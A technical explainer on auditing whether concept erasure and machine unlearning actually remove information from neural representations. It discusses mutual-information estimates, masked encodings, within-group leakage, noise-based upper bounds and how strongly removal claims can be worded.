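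A small value limits how many texts can be revealing. Mutual information is the average, over all texts, of the KL divergence from the label's probabilities given the text's representation to the label's overall frequencies, and no text contributes a negative amount. A text whose representation makes gender 90% certain contributes 0.53 bits. If the average is 0.01 bits, at most 1.9% of texts can contribute that much, and if it is 0.001 bits, at most 0.19% can. Guaranteeing that no individual is exposed would require a limit on the largest contribution, which the average does not provide.

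### Parts that reveal nothing separately

An auditor may also get exact zeros by testing a representation piece by piece. Suppose a network must store a one-bit message. It draws a random key, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and stores the key at one token position. At another position, it stores the key again, unchanged if the message is 0 and flipped if the message is 1.

This is the two-sign example without the noise, with the key in place of the hidden coin A. Neither position alone has any mutual information with the message, but together they contain the full bit, because the message is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ.

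Testing pairs of positions would not solve the problem in general. With two independent keys, the network can store each key at its own position and the message, masked by both keys, at a third. Any two of the three positions are then jointly independent of the message. Similarly, all 294,528 pairs of coordinates in a 768-coordinate representation could pass the test even though the full representation determines the attribute. A removal claim therefore needs an estimate for all the activations that later computation could combine. In a language model, these usually span several token positions, because later attention layers read from many positions at once.

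### Independence overall and within groups

The chain rule for mutual information shows where the hidden bit comes from:

I(Z₁, Z₂; C) = I(Z₁; C) + I(Z₂; C | Z₁).

The second term, the information Z₂ adds about C once Z₁ is known, can be large even when I(Z₂; C) is zero. In the masked message, the first term is zero and the second is 1 bit.

The same can happen when the additional knowledge comes from outside the model. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of female surgeons, male surgeons, female nurses and male nurses. One coordinate is 1 for female surgeons and male nurses, and −1 for the other two groups. Overall, the coordinate is independent of gender, but a reader who knows a person's profession can determine the person's gender from the coordinate with certainty.

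In the reverse case, a representation reveals gender overall, but only through profession. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) uses biographies of surgeons and nurses, about 88% of whom are male surgeons or female nurses. In these data, profession alone contains 0.47 bits of information about gender, so no erasure method can bring the overall value near zero and still leave profession perfectly identifiable.

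Pont and Garth compared seven erasure methods, with and without a preprocessing step they designed to separate the unwanted attribute from the task. They chose settings for which a linear predictor could barely recover the attribute overall. They then trained a separate linear predictor on each task class, and nonlinear predictors on all the classes together. Their leakage scale runs from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect prediction. The second dataset contains images of land birds and water birds, and the unwanted attribute is whether the background is land or water.

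| Method | Biographies: linear, within profession | Biographies: nonlinear, overall | Birds: linear, within bird type | Birds: nonlinear, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 98.6 | 98.9 | 85.7 | 79.8 |
| LEACE | 95.1 | 98.1 | 72.4 | 74.6 |
| KRaM, a nonlinear method | 58.7 | 76.6 | 44.6 | 40.7 |
| Preprocessing, then LEACE | 95.8 | 98.6 | 60.8 | 78.6 |

The three erasure methods in the table had to keep overall linear leakage below 10, which corresponds to an accuracy under 55% when women and men count equally. Within a profession, LEACE's leakage of 95.1 corresponds to an accuracy of almost 98%.

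The group averages explain why LEACE does so badly here. About 90% of the women in the training data are nurses, compared with 13% of the men. Suppose that after LEACE, a coordinate is still one unit higher on average for nurses than for surgeons of the same gender. That difference alone would put the women's overall average about 0.77 units above the men's. But LEACE makes the overall averages equal, so within each profession the women's average has to be about 0.77 units below the men's. If the averages still differ by profession after LEACE, they therefore also differ by gender within each profession.

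These scores show that linear leakage can be low overall but high within groups. They do not show that the overall mutual information was small, because the nonlinear predictors recovered gender almost perfectly without the profession as an input.

Even a linear classifier could reveal gender. After the preprocessing step and LEACE, a linear classifier identified the profession in 94.7% of the test biographies. Guessing "woman" for every predicted nurse and "man" for every predicted surgeon must therefore be right for at least 83% of the biographies, which implies that the representations contain at least 0.32 bits about gender. The linear predictor trained on gender did not recover this information, which is possible because equal averages do not limit the accuracy of a linear boundary.

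### Other populations

The bird images also show how much the value depends on the population. In the training images, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background (land birds on land, water birds on water). In the test images, each type appears equally often on both backgrounds. A representation that recorded only the type of bird would contain 0.54 bits about the background in the training images and exactly zero in the test images. Both values would be correct, although the network and its activations would be the same.

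The way a representation encodes an attribute can also change between populations. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for concept bottleneck models from images of fictional robots. They generated each robot from a list of body parts, so they knew every true concept. The models had to tell two types of robot apart, and saw six foot shapes in training and ten in testing.

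One of the models was a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector instead of a single score. Skirzyński and colleagues trained predictors to tell from these vectors whether a robot's feet were pointed or flat. In four runs, predictors trained on familiar foot shapes were right on 90%, 58%, 30% and 48% of the robots with new shapes. Predictors trained on the new shapes were right on at least 99.4% in every run. An auditor who used only predictors trained on familiar shapes would usually have reported that information about the new robots' feet was missing or weak.

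### Other places in the model

Skirzyński and colleagues also report a case in which the measurement covered the wrong part of the model. They used two leakage measures that Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. Concept–task leakage compares how much the learned and true versions of a concept reveal about the final answer:

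CTLᵢ = max( 0, [ I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y) ] / H(Y) ).

Here Ĉᵢ is the learned version of concept i, Cᵢ is the true one and Y is the answer. A value of 0.1 means that the learned concept contains additional information worth 10% of the answer's entropy. Interconcept leakage makes the same comparison for pairs of concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max( 0, I(Ĉᵢ; Ĉⱼ) / √(H(Ĉᵢ) H(Ĉⱼ)) − I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ) / √(H(Cᵢ) H(Cⱼ)) ).

Parisini and colleagues estimate the terms with KSG and average the results over all concepts or pairs. The next table gives the scores from one run of each of four models trained on the robots.

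| Model | Concept–task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck model | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| CEM | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| ProbCBM, which treats concepts as random variables | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| ECBM, which trains concepts and answer together | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

Unless a person corrects a concept, ECBM predicts the answer directly from its encoding of the image and does not use the concepts at all. Additional information in the concepts would not have helped those predictions, so its measured leakage is almost zero.

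Skirzyński and colleagues also ran a test that reveals this arrangement. They entered ECBM's own concept predictions as if a person had supplied them, rounding each to "present" or "absent". This made ECBM predict from its concepts without changing any of them. Its accuracy on the affected robots fell by 6 points, and it fell by 44.5 points in a version where another AI model had labeled the training concepts.

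*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* calls a path around the concepts a bypass and treats whatever passes through it as part of the concept representation. An auditor who follows this convention would include ECBM's image encoding in the estimate and should then find much additional information.

Averages over single concepts and pairs can also hide a leak within the concepts themselves. In a model with 112 concepts, one concept with a leakage of 0.5 adds less than 0.005 to the average, so the separate scores that Parisini and colleagues also define are worth reading. Even those scores would not detect a masked message. Suppose the true concepts are unrelated to the answer, and the model encodes a random key in one learned concept and the answer masked with that key in another. Neither concept reveals the answer alone, and the two are no more closely related than the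 true concepts are. Both measures would be zero, but the final layers could combine the two concepts to recover the answer exactly. An older score tests larger sets of concepts, but Parisini and colleagues found it very high even for models whose construction rules out leakage.

A near-zero value can also mislead when it is a network's output. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied a small network that compresses 16 input features into 4 numbers and then reconstructs them. They trained it to stop reconstructing one feature, B. Each output unit computes a score, adds a constant called a bias, and replaces negative results with zero. In the main experiment, they trained only the output stage.

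They measured detection by AUROC, where 0.5 means guessing. After the training, B's output had an AUROC of 0.505, so it was almost useless for telling whether B was present. The underlying score was still somewhat higher when B was present, but training had pushed nearly all the results below zero. Restoring the bias to its earlier value raised the AUROC to 0.815. At a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms, the repaired output detected 35.5% of the inputs containing B.

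The inner numbers still contained B, as expected, because the stage that computes them could not change. When Samanta and colleagues trained that stage too, the size of B's contribution to these numbers fell from 0.2 to 0.0023. Restoring the bias no longer helped, and a linear predictor of B from the inner numbers reached an AUROC of only 0.511. A predictor made of many decision trees still reached 0.722, so some information about B remained, but it was fragile. Adding noise equal to 10% of the inner numbers' original size lowered this predictor's AUROC to 0.502.

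Training only the other 15 outputs, with no penalty on B's output, shrank B's contribution almost as much. B took up space that the other features needed, so shrinking B's contribution improved their reconstruction.

A small output can also remain informative. In a version with a smoother activation function, the same training shrank B's output to about a twentieth of its original size, but its AUROC stayed at 0.851.

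These networks are tiny and their data are synthetic, so the effect sizes may not carry over to language models. The bias repair also needed a value saved before the suppression, which an outsider might not have. But an outsider with access to the inner activations could train a new predictor on them, so an estimate at the output is not enough for a model whose weights are public.

### Presence and use

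Information can be present without affecting a model's behavior. In the robot benchmark, a simple predictor could almost always determine from CEM's concept vectors whether an unfamiliar foot was pointed or flat. To see how far the final answer depended on this information, Skirzyński and colleagues compared the answer's average log-odds for robots with pointed and flat feet. The difference was between 7.6 and 13.3 in the four runs with familiar foot shapes, but 7.7, 1.6, 0.1 and 0.9 with unfamiliar ones. In three of the runs, the model therefore made little use of the information when the shapes were unfamiliar.

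A model may ignore gender even when the mutual information between its representation and gender is large. An auditor checking whether decisions depend on gender could therefore raise a false alarm by reporting that value. The value still matters for privacy, because someone else could extract gender from the representation.

Using information beyond the intended concepts is sometimes acceptable. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* gives the example of a model that must recognize reptiles but whose list of concepts omits scales. Forbidding all additional information would make such a model less accurate. The paper calls leakage benign if it helps in such cases and a person can still improve the model's answers by correcting concepts.

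A very small amount of information can still decide an important outcome. Suppose half of the applicants for a job are women, and a system shortlists 1% of all applicants, every one of them a man. No woman has any chance of being shortlisted, yet the mutual information between decision and gender is only about 0.01 bits. Almost all the men are rejected too, so the decision usually reveals little about an applicant's gender.

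## Gathering stronger evidence of removal

A near-zero score is weak evidence of removal by itself. An auditor can strengthen the case by explaining how the edit could have destroyed the information. The case is stronger still if several kinds of predictor fail to recover the information, especially when their results are compared with a suitable reference. The strongest evidence is a proven low upper bound on the mutual information.

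### Finding the step that destroys information

If the original representation revealed gender and the edit is invertible, the edited representation still contains that information, so the estimator must have failed if its estimate is near zero. The auditor should therefore look for an operation that makes the edit irreversible before training any predictor. Such an operation either gives different inputs the same output, as rounding does, or adds noise.

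Removing dimensions is not always enough, because the edit may still be invertible on the representations that occur. If every representation has the form (t, t³), deleting the second coordinate loses nothing, since the first determines it. The auditor can test for this by training a network to reconstruct the original representations from the edited ones. If a gender predictor that worked on the originals also works on the reconstructions, the edited representations still contain information about gender.

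Simai and colleagues checked several invertible edits that steer a language model away from toxic text. One of them, MiMiC, shifts and rescales the activations for toxic prompts to match the mean and covariance of those for harmless prompts. On unedited activations, new predictors told the two kinds of prompt apart with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 71.3% after MiMiC, and it rose to 84.9% when Simai and colleagues applied the inverse of MiMiC's formula to the edited activations and trained predictors again.

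The inverse formula uses only the edited activations, so the first predictors must have missed information in them. The minimum mutual information implied by the accuracy rose from 0.14 to 0.39 bits.

Two simpler edits made toxicity easier to detect, raising accuracy to 99.2% and 100%. They probably shifted the activations of toxic and harmless prompts differently, which would add information about the label. An edit that needs the true label when it runs can leak it this way.

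The erasure method LEOPARD, from *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025), removes information by projecting each representation onto a limited number of directions, for example 50 of BERT's 768, and discarding the rest. Saillenfest and Lemberger criticize two earlier nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, for training invertible functions that only become nearly non-invertible. This matters for an audit because a function that shrinks the difference between representations of women and men to a thousandth of its size is still invertible, so it removes no information.

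According to Saillenfest, erasure with the least possible loss uses a separate one-to-one map for each gender, so each erased point has one possible original of each gender. Choosing which map to apply requires predicting a text's gender from its representation, and errors in this prediction prevent the groups from matching exactly. An auditor can therefore expect some information to remain after such an edit, even if no predictor finds it.

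### Attacking with several kinds of predictor

Simai and colleagues tested their own erasure method, which turns each BERT representation into 512 numbers, with three kinds of predictor trained from scratch. They trained a four-layer network three times, a support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel in seven settings, and a nearest-neighbor classifier in two settings. A nearest-neighbor classifier gives each case the most common label among the closest training cases. The attribute was gender in the Bias in Bios biographies and race, inferred from dialect, in two collections of tweets. The table gives accuracy in percent.

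| Predictor | Bias in Bios | DIAL-MENTION | DIAL-SENTIMENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the more common label | 53.7 | 50.1 | 63.1 |
| Four-layer network | 55.6 | 52.9 | 64.1 |
| Support vector machine | 54.3 | 56.0 | 63.8 |
| Nearest neighbors | 56.8 | 57.3 | 62.4 |

Simai and colleagues conclude that their main findings do not depend on the kind of predictor, but on DIAL-MENTION the choice makes a considerable difference. If we treat the label as balanced, an accuracy of 57.3% implies that the representation contains at least 0.015 bits about race. The network's 52.9% implies 0.0024 bits, about a sixth as much. Nearest neighbors did best on the first two datasets and worst on the third, so an auditor could not have known beforehand which predictor to trust.

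Both figures assume that the accuracy holds for new tweets. Choosing the best of several settings on the test data would make the measured accuracy slightly too high. For their main results, Simai and colleagues trained five versions of each erasure and reported the one with the best balance between usefulness and leakage. This pushes the measured accuracy down, because it favors versions where the predictors happened to do badly.

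Accuracy is a poor measure on DIAL-SENTIMENT, because 63% of the tweets have the same race label. Suppose that, given the representation, the rarer label has a probability of 25% for half of the tweets and 49% for the other half. The best guess is always the more common label, so accuracy stays at 63%. Yet the representation contains 0.045 bits about race, three times the minimum we calculated for DIAL-MENTION. Held-out cross-entropy would reveal this information.

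A direct test of independence did find dependence in both sets of tweets. Simai and colleagues used the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a kernel-based measure of dependence that, for suitable kernels, is zero only if two variables are independent. In each of 20 separate subsamples, they compared the HSIC of held-out data with its values after 500 random shuffles of the labels, using a 5% significance level. The table shows the number of subsamples in which the test rejected independence after erasure.

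| Cases per subsample | DIAL-MENTION | DIAL-SENTIMENT |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2,000 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 5,000 | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

If the variables were independent, the test would reject independence by chance in about one subsample in 20, and the probability of ten or more rejections would be about one in 100 million. The erased representations therefore still depend on race, even on DIAL-SENTIMENT, where no predictor beat guessing the most common label by more than a percentage point. An auditor with only 1,000 cases would have found no sign of this dependence. For unedited BERT representations, the test rejected independence in every subsample of 1,000.

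Erasure reduced HSIC at least 84-fold on DIAL-MENTION and 67-fold on DIAL-SENTIMENT. These factors do not measure the change in mutual information. Simai and colleagues prove that two pairs of variables can have the same HSIC but different mutual information, because shrinking a representation toward zero lowers its HSIC without removing any information. They normalize the length of each representation during training so that the encoder cannot lower HSIC this way.

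LEOPARD directly matches the groups' distributions. It measures the distance between them with the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the average similarity of cases within each group with the average similarity across groups. With the Gaussian kernels LEOPARD uses, this distance is zero only if the distributions are the same. In the variant that worked best on the biographies, Saillenfest and Lemberger first apply a version of LEACE, because reducing this distance alone may not fully equalize the group averages.

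With 50 dimensions left, their networks predicted gender in Bias in Bios with 54.1% accuracy, against 53.5% for guessing. This is lower than the 56.8% in the audit by Simai and colleagues, but it may not mean better removal, because 54.1% is an average over five runs of one kind of predictor, while 56.8% is the highest result from three kinds. A nearest-neighbor attack on LEOPARD's output might also have recovered more information about gender.

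On tweets, race could still be predicted with about 57% accuracy after LEOPARD was applied, compared with 50% for guessing. This is similar to the DIAL-MENTION result, but Saillenfest and Lemberger used different data and a different encoder, so the two figures can't be used to rank the methods.

Different measures can also rank removal methods differently. On the Bias in Bios dataset, gender could be predicted with 58.8% accuracy after FaRM and 54.1% after LEOPARD with 50 dimensions, so LEOPARD did better by accuracy. FaRM did better by description length, with 237 kilobits against 194, because a longer description means gender is harder to extract. An auditor should report both results and base any claim of removal on the less favorable one.

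### Choosing a reference

Guessing is the right baseline for a claim of independence, but not for many other claims. Simai and colleagues sorted the prompts in their toxicity experiment into 20 topics and found that topic alone predicts toxicity with 71.4% accuracy. An edit that preserves topic therefore cannot lower accuracy to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy after MiMiC was 71.3%, almost the same as from topic alone, so an auditor might have concluded that only topic remained. Inverting the formula showed that the match was a coincidence.

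For machine unlearning, the natural reference is a model that someone has retrained without the forgotten data. Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, built a score on this comparison. Let Y indicate whether an image belongs to the forgotten class, and let Zₗ be the activations at layer l. They estimate I(Zₗ; Y) with InfoNCE at each layer. The critic consists of the network's remaining layers, trained anew from random weights, and a final projection. They then calculate the Information Difference Index:

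IDI = Σₗ [ I(Zₗ; Y) in the unlearned model − I(Zₗ; Y) in the retrained model ] / Σₗ [ I(Zₗ; Y) in the original model − I(Zₗ; Y) in the retrained model ].

An index of 1 means the unlearned model has as much information about the forgotten class as the original model, and 0 means it has as much as the retrained model. A negative index means it has less than the retrained model, which Jeon and colleagues call over-unlearning.

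Jeon and colleagues also show why auditing a model's outputs is not enough. They made an image classifier "forget" a class by retraining only its last layer. This method did better than five published methods on a membership inference attack, a common test of whether a model's outputs reveal its training data. But the classifier's index is 1, because its earlier layers were unchanged.

Among published methods tested on CIFAR-10 photographs, SALUN had an index of 0.94, SCRUB −0.06 and EU-10 −0.35. To check what the index means in practice, Jeon and colleagues gave several models a new output layer and trained it on 2% of the data. On test images of the forgotten class, the SALUN model's accuracy exceeded 82%, while the retrained model's was at most 41%.

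Even 41% is far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. As in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, a model that never saw the class still has information about it, so zero mutual information would be the wrong target. A model with unusually little information about one class might also reveal which class its owner had removed.

An index of zero can also mislead, because differences at separate layers can cancel out. Suppose the mutual information is 0.30 nats at each of two layers in the original model, 0.20 and 0.10 in the retrained one, and 0.25 and 0.05 in the unlearned one. The index is zero, although the first layer still has half of its excess information. It is better to report the layers separately.

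The difference between two lower bounds is not a bound either. If the critic trains badly on the unlearned model but well on the retrained one, the index will be too low, so the auditor should run the planted-signal control on both models. The auditor should also retrain the reference with several seeds to learn how much retrained models normally differ. When no retrained model is available, Jeon and colleagues allow any other unlearned model as the reference, but an index of zero then shows only that the two models are alike.

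### When predictors and similarity measures disagree

Some researchers avoid trained predictors and measure similarities between representations directly. Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Is Probing All You Need?*, call such measurements indicator tasks. They first labeled 10,000 words as feminine and 10,000 as masculine by the position of their original BERT representations along a gender direction, leaving out openly gendered words such as "queen". They then applied RLACE, a linear erasure method, to the representations.

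After erasure, the accuracy of a linear predictor of these labels fell from 99.95% to 48.7%, about the level of guessing, but two other indicators barely changed. WEAT, which measures whether feminine words are closer to words about family and masculine words closer to words about careers, fell from 1.17 to 1.13; values above 0.8 count as large. The correlation between a word's original gender bias and the share of biased words among its 100 nearest neighbors fell from 0.638 to 0.601.

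The results disagree because RLACE is designed to defeat linear predictors and the first test used one, while the neighbor correlation is close to a nearest-neighbor predictor, which can follow a curved boundary. Levy and colleagues give part of this explanation. A trained nonlinear predictor might have agreed with the indicators. In a later audit by Simai and colleagues, nearest neighbors found more than a network on two of three datasets, which also suggests that the kind of pattern a method can detect matters more than whether it involves training.

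Indicators also have problems. A word has a separate representation for each sentence it occurs in, so its nearest neighbors may include other occurrences of the same word. The correlation could then stay high because the representation identifies the word. The label still leaks in that case, but the leak is difficult to remove without destroying the word's meaning.

An indicator can also fail to detect a bias that is present. Levy and colleagues also tried WEAT with words about art, mathematics and science, and found no bias even before erasure, so a near-zero value from those word lists after erasure would not have been evidence of removal.

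### Upper bounds from known noise

Only an upper bound can establish that little information remains, and samples alone cannot provide a useful one for arbitrary representations. In the earlier example of 10 billion cells with randomly assigned labels, the mutual information is one full bit, but 10,000 cases are almost never enough to detect it. If a method certifies "less than half a bit" for 95% of datasets in which the variables are independent, it will also certify this for at least 94.5% of datasets from the cells, where the claim is false. A useful upper bound therefore requires knowledge of how the system produces the representation.

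Poole and colleagues describe a bound for systems that add known noise. Let X be the original representation, Z the noisy version that the system releases, and r(z) any probability density that the auditor chooses. Multiplying and dividing by r(z) inside the logarithm gives

I(X; Z) = E[ ln ( p(Z | X) / p(Z) ) ] = E[ KL( p(· | X) ‖ r ) ] − KL( p(z) ‖ r(z) ).

The last term is never negative, so leaving it out gives an upper bound:

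I(X; Z) ≤ E[ KL( p(· | X) ‖ r ) ].

The auditor can calculate the right-hand side because the noise determines p(z | x). By the data processing inequality, Z cannot contain more information about gender than about X, so the same limit applies to gender, as it does to every other attribute of X. This limit holds for any predictor, including ones nobody has tried.

Suppose the system adds independent Gaussian noise with variance σ² to each coordinate of X, and each coordinate has mean zero and variance s². Let r be a Gaussian with variance s² + σ² in every coordinate. For a coordinate with the value x, the KL divergence is

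½ [ ln( (s² + σ²) / σ² ) + (σ² + x²) / (s² + σ²) − 1 ].

The average of x² is s², so the last two terms cancel on average. This leaves ½ ln(1 + s²/σ²) per coordinate. X does not have to be Gaussian, and its coordinates may be correlated.

At a signal-to-noise ratio s²/σ² of 0.01, the bound is 0.005 nats for one coordinate. With 512 coordinates it is about 2.5 nats, or 3.7 bits, which is more than the entropy of a gender label. Gender can still be recovered at this noise level. If every coordinate is 0.1σ for women and −0.1σ for men before the noise is added, the average of the 512 noisy coordinates identifies gender with 98.8% accuracy. To guarantee at most 0.01 bits with 512 coordinates, the noise would need a standard deviation about 190 times that of the signal, which would make the representation useless for almost any purpose.

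A better choice of r can lower the bound. For each case in a batch, Poole and colleagues set r to the average of the noise distributions around the other cases. This requires no training, and the resulting estimate, averaged over many batches, is an upper bound. Including the case itself in the average gives a lower bound, so the true value lies between the two.

The guarantee applies only to noise that the deployed system actually adds. Without noise, the bound is infinite for continuous representations. LEACE, LEOPARD and the encoder of Simai and colleagues are all deterministic, so the guarantee cannot cover them. Releasing the same text's representation repeatedly also weakens the guarantee. If someone obtains 100 copies with fresh noise, averaging them raises the signal-to-noise ratio from 0.01 to 1, which raises the bound for one coordinate from 0.005 to 0.35 nats.

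CLUB, the contrastive log-ratio upper bound, appears to avoid the need for known noise. It is the average log probability of the target for genuine pairs, minus the same average for randomly re-matched pairs:

E_true[ ln p(y | x) ] − E_mix[ ln p(y | x) ].

With the true conditional distribution p, this is an upper bound. It exceeds the mutual information by the average over targets y of ln p(y) − E[ ln p(y | X) ], where the expectation is over X alone. This gap is never negative, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms.

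For learned representations, p is unknown, so a trained predictor q replaces it, and CLUB is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. A predictor that ignores x gives the same probabilities to genuine and re-matched pairs, so the CLUB value is zero whatever the true value. In the two-sign example, the logistic predictor always outputs 50%, so CLUB would give an upper bound of 0 bits when the true value is 0.320. A learned CLUB value near zero can therefore result from the same training failure as a near-zero lower bound, so it does not prove that the true value is near zero.

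### What perfect erasure costs

The usefulness of an erased representation is further evidence, because perfect erasure has a minimum cost. Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, study how much information about the original X a representation Z can keep if it is independent of an attribute A. The answer is

I(Z; X) = I(Z; X | A) ≤ H(X | A).

Since H(X) − H(X | A) equals I(X; A), the smallest possible loss is the information X contained about the attribute, which is at most one bit for gender. A representation reaches this minimum when someone who knows both Z and A can recover X exactly.

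Chowdhury and colleagues assume that there are finitely many representations and that each occurs in only one group. A deterministic function can then reach the limit only if the groups' distributions are permutations of each other, for example if each group has two equally common representations. They state that the limit cannot be reached otherwise, but a function that uses randomness can sometimes reach it.

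Suppose women's two representations each have probability 1/2, while men's two have probabilities 3/4 and 1/4. The function can give both groups the outputs 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Women's first representation becomes 1, and their second becomes 2 or 3. Men's rarer representation becomes 2, and their more common one becomes 1 or 3. The output is independent of gender, but together with gender it identifies the original representation.

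The one-bit limit on lost information does not determine which information survives. In the earlier example, with equal numbers of female surgeons, male surgeons, female nurses and male nurses, merging women and men within each profession erases gender and keeps one bit, the profession. Merging female surgeons with male nurses, and male surgeons with female nurses, also erases gender and keeps one bit, but that bit reveals the profession only to someone who already knows the gender. MUtE addresses this ambiguity by favoring edits in which the female and male versions of each text differ by roughly the same shift.

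The loss of accuracy can be much larger for tasks related to the attribute. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of women and men, and 88% of the women are nurses while 88% of the men are surgeons. A classifier using a representation that is independent of gender must guess "nurse" equally often for both groups. Its error rates for women and men then add up to at least 76 percentage points, so its accuracy cannot exceed 62%. If a profession classifier exceeds 62% accuracy on the erased representations, they must still contain gender information.

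Removing an attribute from a representation can leave unrelated content intact. In a simulation, Simai and colleagues varied how strongly the attribute depended on one of three hidden coordinates. Their predictors of the attribute performed near chance at every strength. As the dependence grew, the linked coordinate became harder to recover, but the other two remained almost perfectly recoverable.

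### Matching the wording to the evidence

The table first lists results that rule out a claim of complete removal, then goes roughly from weaker to stronger evidence of removal. Each statement applies only to the population, layer and token positions that the auditor examined.

| Evidence | Strongest wording it permits |
|---|---|
| The edit is invertible on the data | "The edit removed no information." |
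| A valid lower bound is reliably above zero | "At least 0.015 bits about race remain." |
| One predictor scores near zero | "This predictor did not find gender." |
| Several kinds of predictor score near zero and pass the shuffled and planted-signal controls | "None of our predictors found gender. They would have detected the kinds of signal we planted, down to 0.015 bits." |
| The same, and the edit has a known irreversible step | "The edit discards 718 of 768 dimensions, and none of our predictors found gender in the rest." |
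| Estimates at every layer match those for several retrained models, with the same controls | "We found no more information about the forgotten class than in models trained without it." |
| A proof that group averages are equal in the population | "No linear predictor has a lower expected cross-entropy than a constant guess." |
| An upper bound calculated from noise that the deployed system adds | "One release of the representation contains at most 0.01 bits about gender, whatever method anyone uses." |
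| A proof that the deployed system's output is independent of the attribute | "The representation contains no information about gender." |
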